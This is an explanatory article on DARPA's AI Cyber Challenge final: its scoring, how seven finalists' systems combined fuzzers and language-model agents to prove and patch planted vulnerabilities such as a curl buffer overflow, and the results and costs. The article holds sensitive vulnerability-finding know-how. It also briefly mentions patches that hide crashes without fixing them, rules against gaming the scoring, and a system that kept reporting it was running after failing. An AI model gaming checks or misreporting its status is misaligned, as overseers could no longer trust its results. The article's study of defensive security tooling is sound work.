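Suppose a system has 12 hours for a full scan. After three hours it submits a PoV. With nine hours left, the time factor is 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875, so the PoV is worth 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. At the fourth hour an alert arrives that describes the same vulnerability, and at the sixth hour the system correctly judges it to be valid. Six of the eight hours allowed for answering remain, so the factor is 0.5 + 6/16 = 0.875, and the verdict earns 0.875 points. The system also submits a patch at the sixth hour, worth 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. It then bundles all three, which earns half the combined PoV and patch scores plus 3 points, or (1.75 + 4.5)/2 + 3 = 6.125 points.

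In the careful case, the system makes only these four submissions. In the careless case, it also sends 12 worthless ones, such as PoVs that cause no crash and patches that fix nothing. In the last case, it sends no worthless submissions, but its patch stops only the system's own PoV, and a PoV from another team still crashes the program.

| | Careful | Careless | Defective patch |
|---|---|---|---|
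| PoV | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Alert assessment | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Patch | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Bundle | 6.125 | 6.125 | −0.875 |
| Sum | 13.25 | 13.25 | 1.75 |
| Accurate submissions | 4 of 4 | 4 of 16 | 2 of 4 |
| Accuracy multiplier | 1 | 0.684 | 0.938 |
| **Task score** | **13.25** | **9.06** | **1.64** |

Twelve bad submissions reduce the careless system's score by about a third, but a single defective patch reduces the score by almost nine-tenths. The defective patch earns no points, and it makes the bundle subtract points instead of adding them, because the patch has not repaired the vulnerability that the alert describes. The accuracy multiplier accounts for only about a tenth of a point of that loss.

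### What the scoring rewarded

Systems earned the most points for repairing vulnerabilities. A system that immediately proved a vulnerability but did nothing more earned 2 points, while one that also repaired it and bundled the patch with the PoV could earn 12. Even a patch submitted in the last minute was worth more than the fastest PoV.

Speed mattered less than the early bonus suggests. Holding back a patch for an hour of extra testing lowered the patch's score by at most half a point in a delta scan or a quarter of a point in a full scan, and the bundle's score by half as much. As the worked example shows, losing those points was worth it to avoid a defective patch.

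The scoring penalised false reports only on tasks where a system also earned points. The multiplier applied to each task separately, so a system that got nothing right on a task scored zero on it, whether it sent no false reports or a thousand. The formula therefore ignored the burden on maintainers, who are worse off receiving a thousand false reports and no true ones than receiving no reports at all. The organisers could still disqualify a team for gaming the scoring.

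### What the scoring left out

DARPA's guide defines a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an input crash the program through a harness, so a PoV only had to cause such a crash. The systems did not have to turn the crash into control over a computer, which the Cyber Grand Challenge had tested with its exploits. A flaw that could only stop a program therefore earned as much as one that could let an attacker run code of their choice. This suited a contest about defence, since maintainers usually want to fix both, but the scores measure only part of what an attacker has to do. They also don't show whether a system could tell which flaws were urgent.

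Patches could pass the automatic tests and still be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues later ran two patch-writing programs on the same vulnerabilities, one patch for the image library libavif stopped the crash but gave the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another, for a library that unpacks archives, was supposed to reject dangerous links between files but instead rewrote harmless ones. The projects' tests caught neither mistake. In the contest, the organisers added their own tests, and people reviewed the patches after the round. The scoring guide provides for a review of "quality and integrity" but gives no criteria beyond the general rules, which prohibit tricks such as disabling a sanitizer. DARPA considered further measures of quality, including how much a patch slows the program, but did not include them in the score.

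Systems earned no points for writing harnesses, although the shortage of harnesses was one of the main limits on fuzzing before the contest. All the scored tasks came with harnesses, and systems earned no points for flaws in code that no harness reached. Another five tasks came without harnesses. Participation in these was voluntary, and the guide provided no separate budget for them. A system that wrote a good harness for one of them might receive some public recognition from the organisers.

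## How did the finalists' systems work?

All seven finalists ran fuzzers to look for vulnerabilities and had language models write patches. For other tasks, such as reading code for mistakes, writing PoVs and judging finished patches, some teams used models and others used older tools. The systems were Atlantis (Team Atlanta), Buttercup (Trail of Bits), RoboDuck (Theori), Artiphishell (Shellphish), BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug), FuzzingBrain (All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain) and Lacrosse (from the team of the same name).

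Zhang and colleagues compared the seven finalists' systems by reading each team's submitted code, and they relied on the code where it differed from the team's own description. Many of these researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, so they were describing their own team's system as well as their rivals'. They sent their descriptions to all seven teams, and three confirmed them.

### A planted mistake in curl

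curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet, and a great many other products include it. For one delta scan in the final, the organisers added support for an extra header, X-Powered-By, in which a web server can name the software it runs. AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V4 + XHTTPwned*, the organisers' page on this task, gives the code. Slightly simplified, two lines matter:

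```c
char *value = Curl_copy_header_value(hd);
memcpy(data->req.xpoweredby, value, strlen(value));
```

The first line copies the server's text into new memory of the right size. The second copies it again into a 64-byte array, but uses the text's length instead of the array's. A header value longer than 64 characters therefore runs past the end of the array, much as a long name did in `greet`.

The organisers considered this mistake easy to trigger and understand. In daniel.haxx.se's *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's lead developer similarly called the flaws planted in his project "rather straight forward". Yet ordinary fuzzing missed the mistake when Zhang and colleagues tested it after the contest, in three runs of up to six hours on 16 processor cores.

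To prove the vulnerability, a system had to pick a suitable harness out of 17 and write an input in that harness's format. curl's harnesses take a series of records, each with a type, a length and a value, and some records hold the replies of a simulated server. A reply has to be valid enough for curl to start reading its headers, and it has to include an X-Powered-By header followed by more than 64 characters.

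### Fuzzing with a model's help

Before the contest, five teams collected seeds (sample inputs for a fuzzer to start from), mostly from OSS-Fuzz and GitHub. Most of their systems matched the seeds to harnesses by comparing names, formats or the code they reached. Old curl inputs can help a fuzzer reach the code that handles HTTP headers. But curl had no code for the X-Powered-By header until the organisers added some, so there was no particular reason for old inputs to contain the name, and a fuzzer is unlikely to produce its twelve characters by chance.

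A dictionary solves that problem by giving the fuzzer a list of strings to insert. Once the fuzzer has the header's name, it only has to make the value longer, which fuzzers do routinely. Four teams generated dictionaries. Atlantis used a model to write them, while Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse extracted strings from the code with conventional tools.

Every system except FuzzingBrain also had a model write seeds. The model usually wrote a Python script that produced the input, rather than the input itself. For curl, such a script can put together the server's reply and calculate each record's length, which a model writing raw bytes could easily get wrong.

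Even with good seeds, a fuzzer eventually stops reaching new code. Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell then turned to an agent, a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step. The agent examined where the fuzzer was stuck and wrote an input meant to get further. Theori (2025) reports that RoboDuck's agent often reached new code even when the fuzzer's starting seeds already seemed to cover everything the fuzzer could find.

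Another approach was to have the model describe the whole input format as a grammar, from which the fuzzer could produce any number of valid inputs. Artiphishell had a component called Grammar Guy that, according to Trail of Bits, wrote grammars and kept revising them by looking at the code paths their inputs had not yet reached. Atlantis used its own notation, Testlang, and treated the model's description as a guess, so a wrong description wasted time but could not produce a false result.

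A few teams changed the fuzzers themselves. Artiphishell used a model to annotate the program's code, marking which internal values the fuzzer should count as progress. No other team tried this. Atlantis and BugBuster steered some of their fuzzers towards suspicious parts of the code. Atlantis was the only system to use symbolic execution, which Mechanical Phish had combined with fuzzing in 2016. Kim and colleagues found that no single fuzzer suited every harness, so for C programs they ran several side by side. One service collected the inputs from all of them, dropped the redundant ones and passed the rest back.

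### Direct search by a model

A model can also look for the mistake by reading the code, and then write a PoV for it. Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Artiphishell all did this. Theori published the most detailed account of how such a search works. The submitted code contradicts Theori's claim that no other team had models write PoVs directly.

RoboDuck began by collecting candidates, places in the code that might contain a vulnerability. In a delta scan, an agent read the change and looked for mistakes it might have caused. A second agent did the same with a shortened version, after the system had removed code that probably did not matter. For curl, the agents would have seen the faulty copy from the start.

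A full scan was harder because running agents over an entire codebase would have cost too much. RoboDuck instead sent models either a single function or several related files at a time, and asked each model once for any mistakes. It also ran the static analyser Infer on C programs. Infer flags operations that it cannot prove safe, and by Theori's criteria about 99.9% of its reports were false alarms.

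RoboDuck filtered these candidates in two stages. It first asked a model for a one-word answer, "likely" or "unlikely", and used the probability the model assigned to each word to compute a score between 0 and 1. This cost about $0.001 per report. RoboDuck then sent the top fifth of the reports to an agent that could browse the source code, at about $0.50 each. For 10,000 reports, the two stages together would cost about $1,010, while sending every report to the agent would cost $5,000. Lacrosse ranked its candidates by a weighted vote among several models, and Artiphishell used a weighted vote among models and other tools.

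The filter matters even though the planted flaws were easy to find. curl's lead developer suspected that the teams' main difficulty was the number of other problems their tools reported, some of them wrongly. One commercial tool had recently reported more than 600 potential issues in curl.

Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) shows these steps on a planted vulnerability from a practice round. The organisers had hidden a back door in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, and had broken up the code with comments full of random characters. They expected it to be hard to trigger but fairly easy to patch. A model read the code and reported that a function placed data from the network in memory and then executed it. The scoring step, which cost $0.004, rated the report 100% likely. For about $0.80 more, an agent traced the path from the harness to the back door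 and listed five conditions that an input had to meet.

The next step was to write such an input. In Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell, an agent first tried to get the program to run the suspicious code, and only then tried to trigger the error. For each harness, RoboDuck also had an agent write an encoder, a Python function that turns meaningful values, such as a user name and a password, into the bytes the harness expects. The system tested the encoder separately and reused it for every later attempt on that harness. With a similar encoder for curl, an agent could pass in a long X-Powered-By value without having to work out the records and lengths.

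RoboDuck ran three such agents on each candidate, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o3. It stopped the others as soon as one crashed the program. One of the agents succeeded on the FreeRDP back door after some trouble with the format of a tag.

A real mistake in FreeRDP, an integer overflow in code that reads information about a user's monitors, took more work. Infer supplied only a line number and the type of error. The agent's early inputs never reached the function, so it used a second agent with a debugger, which found that the program had stopped because the input lacked an identifier required by the protocol. The agent triggered the overflow after 40 minutes and about $4.25 of model use. Theori's ordinary fuzzing had never found it, despite many hours on many processor cores. FreeRDP's developers had fixed the overflow after the model's training data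 ended, so the model could hardly have learned the fix in training. However, Theori picked this run from more than 100 gigabytes of logs, and says that the system spotted the bug several times but rarely triggered it.

### How the two routes fed each other

A failed PoV may still be a good seed for a fuzzer. Suppose a model writes a valid reply for curl with an X-Powered-By value of only 40 characters. The reply doesn't cause a crash, but it gets past the part that is hard for a fuzzer. The fuzzer can then lengthen the value. All five systems whose agents wrote PoVs passed such attempts to their fuzzers. Theori saw cases where the fuzzer used them to crash the program before the agent could.

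Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell also passed information from their fuzzers to their agents. The agents received a record of which code the fuzzers had covered, along with inputs that had reached a suspicious line without triggering an error there. An agent with such an input did not have to work out how to reach the line. Buttercup and FuzzingBrain passed inputs only from the agents to the fuzzers.

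The system checked each crash before submission, whichever route had produced it. Atlantis reran each PoV in a copy of the organisers' environment. In a delta scan, it also ran the PoV on the old version of the program, because a crash there meant the new change had not caused it. It then compared stack traces, the lists of functions running when the program crashed, to see whether two PoVs showed the same vulnerability. All seven systems submitted new PoVs as soon as they could, as the scoring encouraged.

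### Writing and testing a patch

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), which reuses some of the contest's Java tasks, lists what a patching program starts from: the source code, a PoV, the harness, a script that runs the functional tests and, in a delta scan, the change that introduced the vulnerability. It has to return a diff, a text that lists the lines to remove and add. The finalists' systems all went through roughly the same steps:

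```
find the cause -> write a patch -> build -> rerun the PoV
  -> run the tests -> remove duplicates -> submit
```

If the build, the PoV or a test failed, the system tried again. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the patching part of Atlantis, adds that this process had to run continuously alongside the fuzzers, because new PoVs could arrive at any time, and that a failure in one part could stop the whole system.

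**Finding the cause.** The sanitizer reports where the program failed, which may be far from the mistake. For example, one function may release memory too early, and the program may crash only when another function uses that memory later. Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell therefore had an agent work out the cause before they generated a patch. Comparing several PoVs for the same vulnerability can help, and Buttercup used up to 15. In curl, the mistake and the crash are on the same line, so this step is easy.

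**Writing the patch.** All the systems gave the model the sanitizer's report and any patches that had already failed, and let it search the code. FuzzingBrain and BugBuster added advice on more than 40 kinds of flaw. Models often get the line numbers wrong when they write patches as diffs, so RoboDuck placed each change by matching the surrounding text instead. In one practice run on Nginx, similar code appeared in several places, and this method failed repeatedly until the agent split its patch into four.

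The organisers suggest two patches on their page about the curl task, but both are flawed. One always copies 64 bytes. That stops the overflow, but when a server sends a short value such as "PHP/8.2", curl reads far past the end of it, which is a new memory error. The other copies only as many bytes as there are in the text already in the array. The array is presumably empty at that point, so curl would copy nothing and the new feature would no longer work. A better patch would copy the whole value or its first 63 characters, whichever is shorter, and then add a closing zero.

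**Checking the patch.** A check that only reran the original PoV would accept both of the organisers' suggestions. curl's ordinary tests are older than the planted feature, so they probably would not detect its loss either. All seven systems rebuilt the program and reran at least one PoV, and all except BugBuster ran the project's tests. Most used only a few PoVs while revising a patch and tried more before submitting it.

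Artiphishell also fuzzed each patched program for five minutes. That would probably have exposed the patch that always copies 64 bytes, since almost any short X-Powered-By value triggers the new error. Atlantis asked a model whether the patch dealt with the cause. This check is meant to detect patches that hide a mistake without correcting it. Team Atlanta's example is a Java patch that stops a crash by catching every error the program produces.

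Building takes time, which limits how many patches a system can try. According to Team Atlanta, checking a single patch for Nginx took more than ten minutes. Atlantis and Artiphishell reused parts of earlier builds to speed this up.

**Learning from failure.** In five of the systems, a model examined each failed attempt before the next one. Buttercup had a separate agent that looked at which step had gone wrong and gave the other agents instructions for correcting it.

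**Removing duplicates.** Several PoVs often show the same mistake, and the contest penalised a team for submitting a second patch for it. Atlantis, Buttercup, Artiphishell and BugBuster therefore tested each patch against all their PoVs and looked for the smallest set of patches that stopped every one. If patch A stopped PoVs 1 and 2 but not a newly found PoV 3, Atlantis and BugBuster would keep A and look for a patch for PoV 3 alone. Buttercup and Artiphishell would start again with all three, and might find a patch B that stopped them all. B is the better answer, but if the system has already submitted A, one of the two is redundant. Artiphishell reduced this risk by waiting at least an hour before submitting a patch, while Atlantis submitted at once and earned more for speed.

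Three teams scored with a PoV, a patch and a bundle on the curl task. The task contained a second planted mistake, which a system could trigger only by encrypting its input correctly, and Zhang and colleagues report that no system did so. The three teams' PoVs must therefore have been for the X-Powered-By overflow. Each bundle joined one of these PoVs to a patch that had passed the organisers' tests. The three teams could have earned 12 points each, or 36 in total, and all teams together earned 30.8 on the task. If all of those points came from the overflow, the average submission arrived a little under two hours into the six allowed.

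### Patches without a PoV

Sometimes a mistake is obvious to a reader but very hard to trigger. AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V3* describes another curl task, in which the organisers added an invented protocol that fails when curl uses a pointer that points nowhere. To build an input that triggers the failure, a system has to work out what curl will do to a piece of text over several steps, such as flipping certain bits in every byte, adding a number to each and shifting the result. No team scored with a PoV, but one scored with a patch, which only has to handle the bad pointer, not the calculations.

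RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse wrote patches for suspected vulnerabilities that they had not proved. This let them repair vulnerabilities they could not trigger, but they had no crash to test those patches against, and a patch for a false alarm lowered the team's accuracy.

A patch written before there is a PoV can fail even when the vulnerability is real, as one of RoboDuck's practice runs showed. The system found a buffer overflow in SQLite's code for creating zip files and wrote a patch before it had a PoV. When the PoV arrived, the patched program still failed, and RoboDuck had to start again with the PoV as a test. It also found a second flaw in the same part of SQLite, and its early patch for that one worked.

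All three systems limited the number of untested patches and held them back in case a PoV turned up. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes and submitted them only if enough of its tested patches had succeeded. FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse until the last half hour. After these waits, a correct patch in a six-hour delta scan was worth at most about 5.6 of a possible 6 points for RoboDuck, 4.5 for FuzzingBrain and 3.3 for Lacrosse.

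Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, could also write untested patches, but after a long debate and tests on its own benchmark, the team decided not to submit any. Atlantis always needed a PoV before it tried to patch anything, but a patch could still repair flaws that the PoV hadn't triggered. In shadowsocks-libev, a tool for getting around internet censorship, the organisers had planted the same overflow at five places in one large function. Three systems, two of which required PoVs for patching, repaired some of these overflows without having triggered them, because the model recognised the pattern and corrected the other places too.

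### What each team relied on

| System | Who wrote the PoVs | How it wrote patches | Patches without a PoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Fuzzers and agents | Eight different agents | No |
| Buttercup | Fuzzers and agents | Four agents in a fixed order | No |
| RoboDuck | Mainly agents, with fuzzers as backup | An agent that could consult another about the code | Yes |
| FuzzingBrain | Mainly agents, with fuzzers as backup | One simple agent with many strategies | Yes |
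| Artiphishell | Fuzzers and agents | One agent and one simpler program | No |
| BugBuster | Fuzzers, with seeds from models | One agent in 16 configurations | No |
| Lacrosse | Fuzzers, with seeds from models | One workflow, cheapest models first | Yes |

**Atlantis.** Team Atlanta expected any single method to fail somewhere, so it built several bug finders that had little in common. One group wrote a bug finder for C that changed the program heavily when building it and used models only to write and alter inputs. A second group wrote one for both C and Java that did not change the build and used models much more. A third wrote one for Java that concentrated on calls known to be dangerous. Each task also ran on its own group of machines, so that a problem with one program would not stop work on the rest.

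The team applied the same idea to patching. Zhang and colleagues count eight patching agents in the submitted code. The team built six of them, and the other two, Aider and SWE-Agent, are general coding agents made by others. Team Atlanta's post mentions only six, probably because it leaves out the borrowed ones. Atlantis stopped as soon as one agent produced a patch that passed the checks. Different agents make different mistakes, which is useful only if there is a way to check their answers. The team used sanitizers to check PoVs, and the PoVs to check patches. It also found that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, often did better than larger models on the team's tasks, and it trained a version of Meta's Llama to find the code that a patching agent needed.

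**Buttercup.** In building Buttercup, Trail of Bits relied mostly on its engineers' knowledge of how to divide up the problem. The first principle listed in its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* is that conventional software analysis works really well for certain problems. Buttercup used models only where older tools fell short, and gave each one a small, clearly defined job. In patching, one agent found the cause, another chose a strategy, a third wrote the patch and a fourth examined failures. The team believed mid-tier models would be good enough for such jobs and avoided expensive reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Kim and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as the models Buttercup used.

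**RoboDuck.** Theori chose to use models for every part of the task, although some of its members had been on the team that won the Cyber Grand Challenge with Mayhem. It did so partly because such a system would improve whenever the models did, without extra work. RoboDuck's agents could largely decide what to try next, but their tools were more tightly restricted. They could not run arbitrary commands, and the agent that wrote PoVs could not read the source code and had to ask another agent about it. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) recommends dividing the task, choosing tools carefully, giving complex outputs a fixed structure and adapting to each model.

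Theori found that this flexibility could hide faults. In the FreeRDP run that uncovered the integer overflow, the agent that answered questions about the code returned nothing several times. The agent writing the PoV reworded its questions and succeeded anyway. A conventional program would probably have stopped there, and its engineers would have learned of the problem sooner.

**FuzzingBrain.** This team, one of the smallest, came mainly from Texas A&M University. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) describes its system, which had a simple structure and relied on variety in how it used the models. The system had 23 strategies, each a separate Python script: 12 for full scans, eight for delta scans, two for alerts and one for tasks without a harness. AI tools wrote over 90% of the code. Trail of Bits, a competitor, considered it the most "AI-forward" of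 the finalists. FuzzingBrain's fuzzing was basic by comparison, and its fuzzers did not share the inputs they found.

**Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse.** Shellphish tried the widest range of techniques. Its system, Artiphishell, had 53 components, and the team had to build its own platform to start them and pass data between them. To write patches, Artiphishell used both an agent that could explore the code freely and a simpler program that collected evidence by conventional analysis and then prompted a model once. It kept all the candidate patches and preferred those that stopped the most PoVs.

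42-b3yond-6ug, also an academic team, wanted technology that was simple and stable. It usually removed the more elaborate parts of methods it borrowed from academic research. Its system, BugBuster, searched for vulnerabilities by fuzzing and conventional analysis, with models in minor roles such as writing seeds. BugBuster's single patching agent used different amounts of context and different settings for how much a model's answers vary.

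Lacrosse had a central program that directed 300 to 500 fuzzers. When one of them crashed the target, a model wrote a structured description of the vulnerability, which the system used to plan a patch. Lacrosse tried cheap models first and moved to expensive ones if they failed. Its models also looked for mistakes in the code, but their findings went directly to patching, and no agent tried to write PoVs for them.

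The teams' attitudes to models also affected how they handled the SARIF alerts. Atlantis and Buttercup confirmed an alert only when one of their own PoVs matched it and otherwise gave no answer, so they could never earn points by rejecting a false alert. FuzzingBrain did much the same, but let a model confirm an alert when no PoV matched. Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse asked a model for a verdict and submitted it whether positive or negative, though BugBuster looked for a matching PoV when the model was unsure. RoboDuck compared each alert with its list of candidates, rejected the alert if it found no match, and changed its answer if new evidence appeared later.

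## What did the systems find and fix, and at what cost?

Together, the seven systems in the final found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities the organisers had planted, and repaired 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, nearly 40 systems found 22 of 59 and repaired 15 (11 in C and four in Java). They found vulnerabilities in all five projects and repaired some in four, according to DARPA. Team Atlanta reports that its system, Atlantis, also found and patched a real bug in the database SQLite3. The seven teams with the highest scores received $2 million each and went on to the final.

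### Two sets of percentages

In the final, the systems found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and repaired 43. Published success rates differ because DARPA first counted 70 planted vulnerabilities, then reviewed its count and corrected the total to 63. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* uses the original total and reports that the systems found 77% and repaired 61%. The current version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) uses the corrected total and reports 86% and 68%.

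The corrected announcement still wrongly describes the 68% as a share of "the vulnerabilities identified". The systems repaired 43 vulnerabilities, which is 68% of the 63 planted but 80% of the 54 they found. In the semifinal, the systems repaired 15 of the 22 they found, which is also 68%. Repairs therefore rose from 25% to 68% of the vulnerabilities planted but only from 68% to 80% of those found, so most of the improvement came from finding more.

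The rise in the share of vulnerabilities found, from 37% to 86%, reflects both better systems and changes in the competition. The finalists had another year to prepare and newer models, but the final also had looser submission rules and more uniform projects.

DARPA also reported that the finalists' systems analysed 54 million lines of code, but that figure almost certainly counts the same code several times. The 24 projects in the scored tasks contain fewer than 10 million lines in total, excluding comments, according to the sizes that Zhang and colleagues list. Wireshark accounts for about half of those lines and appeared in seven tasks.

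### Scores, prizes and submissions

The last two columns below come from the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report. Both columns may include some real vulnerabilities as well as planted ones.

| Team | Score | Prize | Vulnerabilities proved | Accurate patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $4 million | 43 | 31 of 37 (84%) |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $3 million | 28 | 19 of 24 (79%) |
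| Theori | 210.7 | $1.5 million | 34 | 20 of 63 (32%) |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | none | 28 | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | none | 28 | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | none | 41 | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | none | 1 | 1 of 3 (33%) |

Trail of Bits (2025) reports the same 28 vulnerabilities and 19 patches for its own system. No team came near the combined total of 54 vulnerabilities by itself, so a maintainer who ran only one of these systems should expect to find noticeably fewer.

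The systems took an average of 45 minutes to produce a patch after a task started, down from two hours in the semifinal. Four teams scored with one-line patches. Trail of Bits scored with the longest patch in the contest, at more than 300 lines, and took its length as a sign that the system understood complex code. That is weak evidence, since a maintainer has to review every line and would usually prefer a shorter repair.

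The systems did less well at judging the 13 SARIF alerts. 42-b3yond-6ug judged ten correctly and Shellphish nine. Eight of the alerts were valid, so a program that called every alert valid would have judged eight correctly. Team Atlanta responded to only eight alerts and confirmed two of the false ones.

The systems rarely made mistakes when matching PoVs to patches and alerts. Of 99 bundles, 91 were correct, and seven of the other eight were matched properly but contained a patch that didn't work.

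### The real vulnerabilities

On the day of the awards, DARPA announced that the finalists' systems had also found 18 real vulnerabilities, six in C and 12 in Java. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C vulnerabilities. According to Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the systems produced 11 patches, all for Java, including three without a PoV. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real vulnerabilities, ten in C and 15 in Java, across ten projects. Twelve were patched.

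None of these sources explains the difference. Timing may account for some of it. DARPA published its count while the organisers were still reporting the vulnerabilities to maintainers, but Zhang and colleagues worked later from the full competition database.

DARPA's count and the longer list may also use different definitions. Four of the ten C entries on the longer list are signed integer overflows, in which a calculation gives a number too large for its type. C does not define what happens next, and a sanitizer can report the error even when the program keeps running normally. Without these four, the list has six C vulnerabilities, the same as DARPA's count. The match may be a coincidence, since the organisers planted an integer overflow of their own in the video decoder dav1d and so did not dismiss such errors on principle.

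The gap of three for Java is harder to trace. Nine of the 15 entries are in PDFBox, a library for reading PDF files, and most of those are crashes in which the program ran out of memory or stack space. People could reasonably disagree about how many separate mistakes caused a group of such crashes.

Most of the Java vulnerabilities were probably not very dangerous. A stack overflow in Java happens when function calls are nested too deeply, and an attacker who causes one can usually stop the program but not take control of it. The C list includes potentially more serious errors, such as reads or writes outside allotted memory in curl and Wireshark. Zhang and colleagues list each error's type but don't rate its severity.

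Not all of these mistakes had necessarily survived years of fuzzing, either. The organisers had some critical projects added to OSS-Fuzz for the contest, and the first bugs in a project that nobody has fuzzed before are usually easy to find. That doesn't apply to curl or Wireshark, which are among the best-tested programs on the list.

### What the $152 figure means

DARPA put the "average cost per competition task" at about $152. It compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which it said can range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The $152 figure is per task, but the comparison could easily lead a reader to conclude that the systems found vulnerabilities for $152 each.

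Carney's slides define the $152 as the cost per "task success", meaning one proof of vulnerability (PoV), patch, alert assessment or bundle. A single vulnerability could yield all four. A bounty, by contrast, normally pays for a distinct flaw in real software, regardless of how many documents the report contains.

According to the same slides, the seven teams spent about $359,000 during the scored round, $82,000 of it on language models and the rest on cloud computing. That is about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted vulnerabilities the systems found, or about $5,000 per vulnerability if the 18 real ones DARPA counted are included. The same total comes to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted vulnerabilities the systems repaired.

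The $152 figure is hard to reproduce even under Carney's definition. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives roughly 2,360 successes, but the counts in Zhang and colleagues' study add up to only about 430 accurate submissions, or about $830 each. DARPA may have included duplicate PoVs, which the scoring treated as neither right nor wrong. Lacrosse, the team with the lowest score, sent more than 1,200 PoVs for one vulnerability, so if duplicates were included, it lowered the average cost more than any other team.

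An estimate of $6,600 is too high for a single system, because seven teams each paid to find many of the same flaws. Individual teams' costs are more informative.

| Team | Models | Cloud | Total | Per vulnerability proved | Per accurate patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $29,400 | $73,900 | $103,300 | $2,400 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $21,100 | $18,500 | $39,600 | $1,400 | $2,100 |
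| Theori | $11,500 | $20,300 | $31,800 | $900 | $1,600 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | $12,200 | $63,200 | $75,400 | $2,700 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | $2,900 | $54,900 | $57,800 | $2,100 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $1,100 | $38,700 | $39,800 | $1,000 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | $600 | $7,100 | $7,800 | $7,800 | $7,800 |

The spending figures come from Zhang and colleagues and add up to slightly less than DARPA's total. The last two columns each divide a team's total spending by one of its counts in the earlier table, so adding them together would count the same spending twice.

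Around $1,000 to $2,500 per proven vulnerability is still cheap compared with a skilled security researcher's time. But these sums cover only one week of computing, not the salaries of the people who built the systems over two years, the development credits, or the organisers' work preparing the projects and checking the patches. Also, two-thirds of the scored tasks were delta scans, which identified the change to examine. Searching a mature codebase with fewer flaws and no such hint would probably cost more per vulnerability.

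No team used up its budget for cloud computing or for AI models. Team Atlanta came closest, spending 87% of its cloud budget and 59% of its model budget, while five of the seven teams spent less than a quarter of their model budgets. About 94% of the spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Trail of Bits concluded that spending on models was worthwhile, since the two highest-placed teams had spent the most on them. The other teams' spending also follows their placement, except that Theori and All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain are out of order. But some of the low spending may have resulted from poor performance, because a system that has crashed stops sending requests to models. Shellphish's low spending was also unintentional, because it had configured its model budget incorrectly.

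Trail of Bits also calculated each team's cost per point and described its own, $181, as remarkably efficient. Theori spent less, $151, and Team Atlanta spent $263. Cost per point depends on the contest's weights and penalties, so it is of little use to a maintainer who wants to know how much it costs to repair a vulnerability.

### Why Team Atlanta won

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to stability, meaning whether a system kept working for the whole round. Atlantis scored in all seven phases. Trail of Bits and Theori kept pace early on, but Trail of Bits stopped making much progress after the third phase and Theori after the fourth. Lacrosse scored only near the beginning. This explanation is more believable because the researchers from Team Atlanta could have credited their victory to better techniques instead.

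A full scan of Wireshark in the third phase most likely caused the trouble at Trail of Bits and Theori. Building Wireshark with its 47 harnesses produces about 21 gigabytes of files. The study puts the disk space needed at about one terabyte, roughly what a system would use if it kept a separate copy of the build for every harness. A system that did not manage its disks carefully could fill them and crash. Theori's logs also show models still working on first-phase tasks during the third phase, so its system had apparently failed to clear away finished work.

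This remains a hypothesis, because the teams chose which logs to send to the organisers, and a system of many machines running in parallel can fail in ways that leave few traces. The hypothesis fits the results on Wireshark, where Team Atlanta noticed that its system did well while others struggled. Wireshark contained 12 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, and six of those 12 came in the last phase, after the two systems had stalled.

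Other failures were simpler:

- Lacrosse's central scheduling machine ran out of memory, and the system could not recover.
- A fault in how 42-b3yond-6ug's system submitted patches cost the team most of its points for repairs.
- Shellphish reported several problems in the system that coordinated its components.
- Atlantis silently failed on every task involving POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, although it continued to report that it was running.

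Team Atlanta had already caught one mistake a few hours before the deadline for submitting Atlantis. The system was supposed to leave the harnesses alone when it wrote patches, and it recognised them by looking for "fuzz" in the file path. A last test showed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the projects, so Atlantis would have treated every file as a harness and repaired nothing. The team corrected the code, but later learned that the names in the scored round did not contain the word.

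Trail of Bits beat Theori to second place because its submissions were more accurate. According to the scoreboard in Carney's slides, Theori's submissions were worth 227.0 points before penalties and Trail of Bits' were worth 220.0. The accuracy multiplier reduced Theori's score by 16.3 points and Trail of Bits' by 0.6, so Theori finished 8.7 points behind, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money. Trail of Bits had guessed that accuracy made the difference before the detailed data came out.

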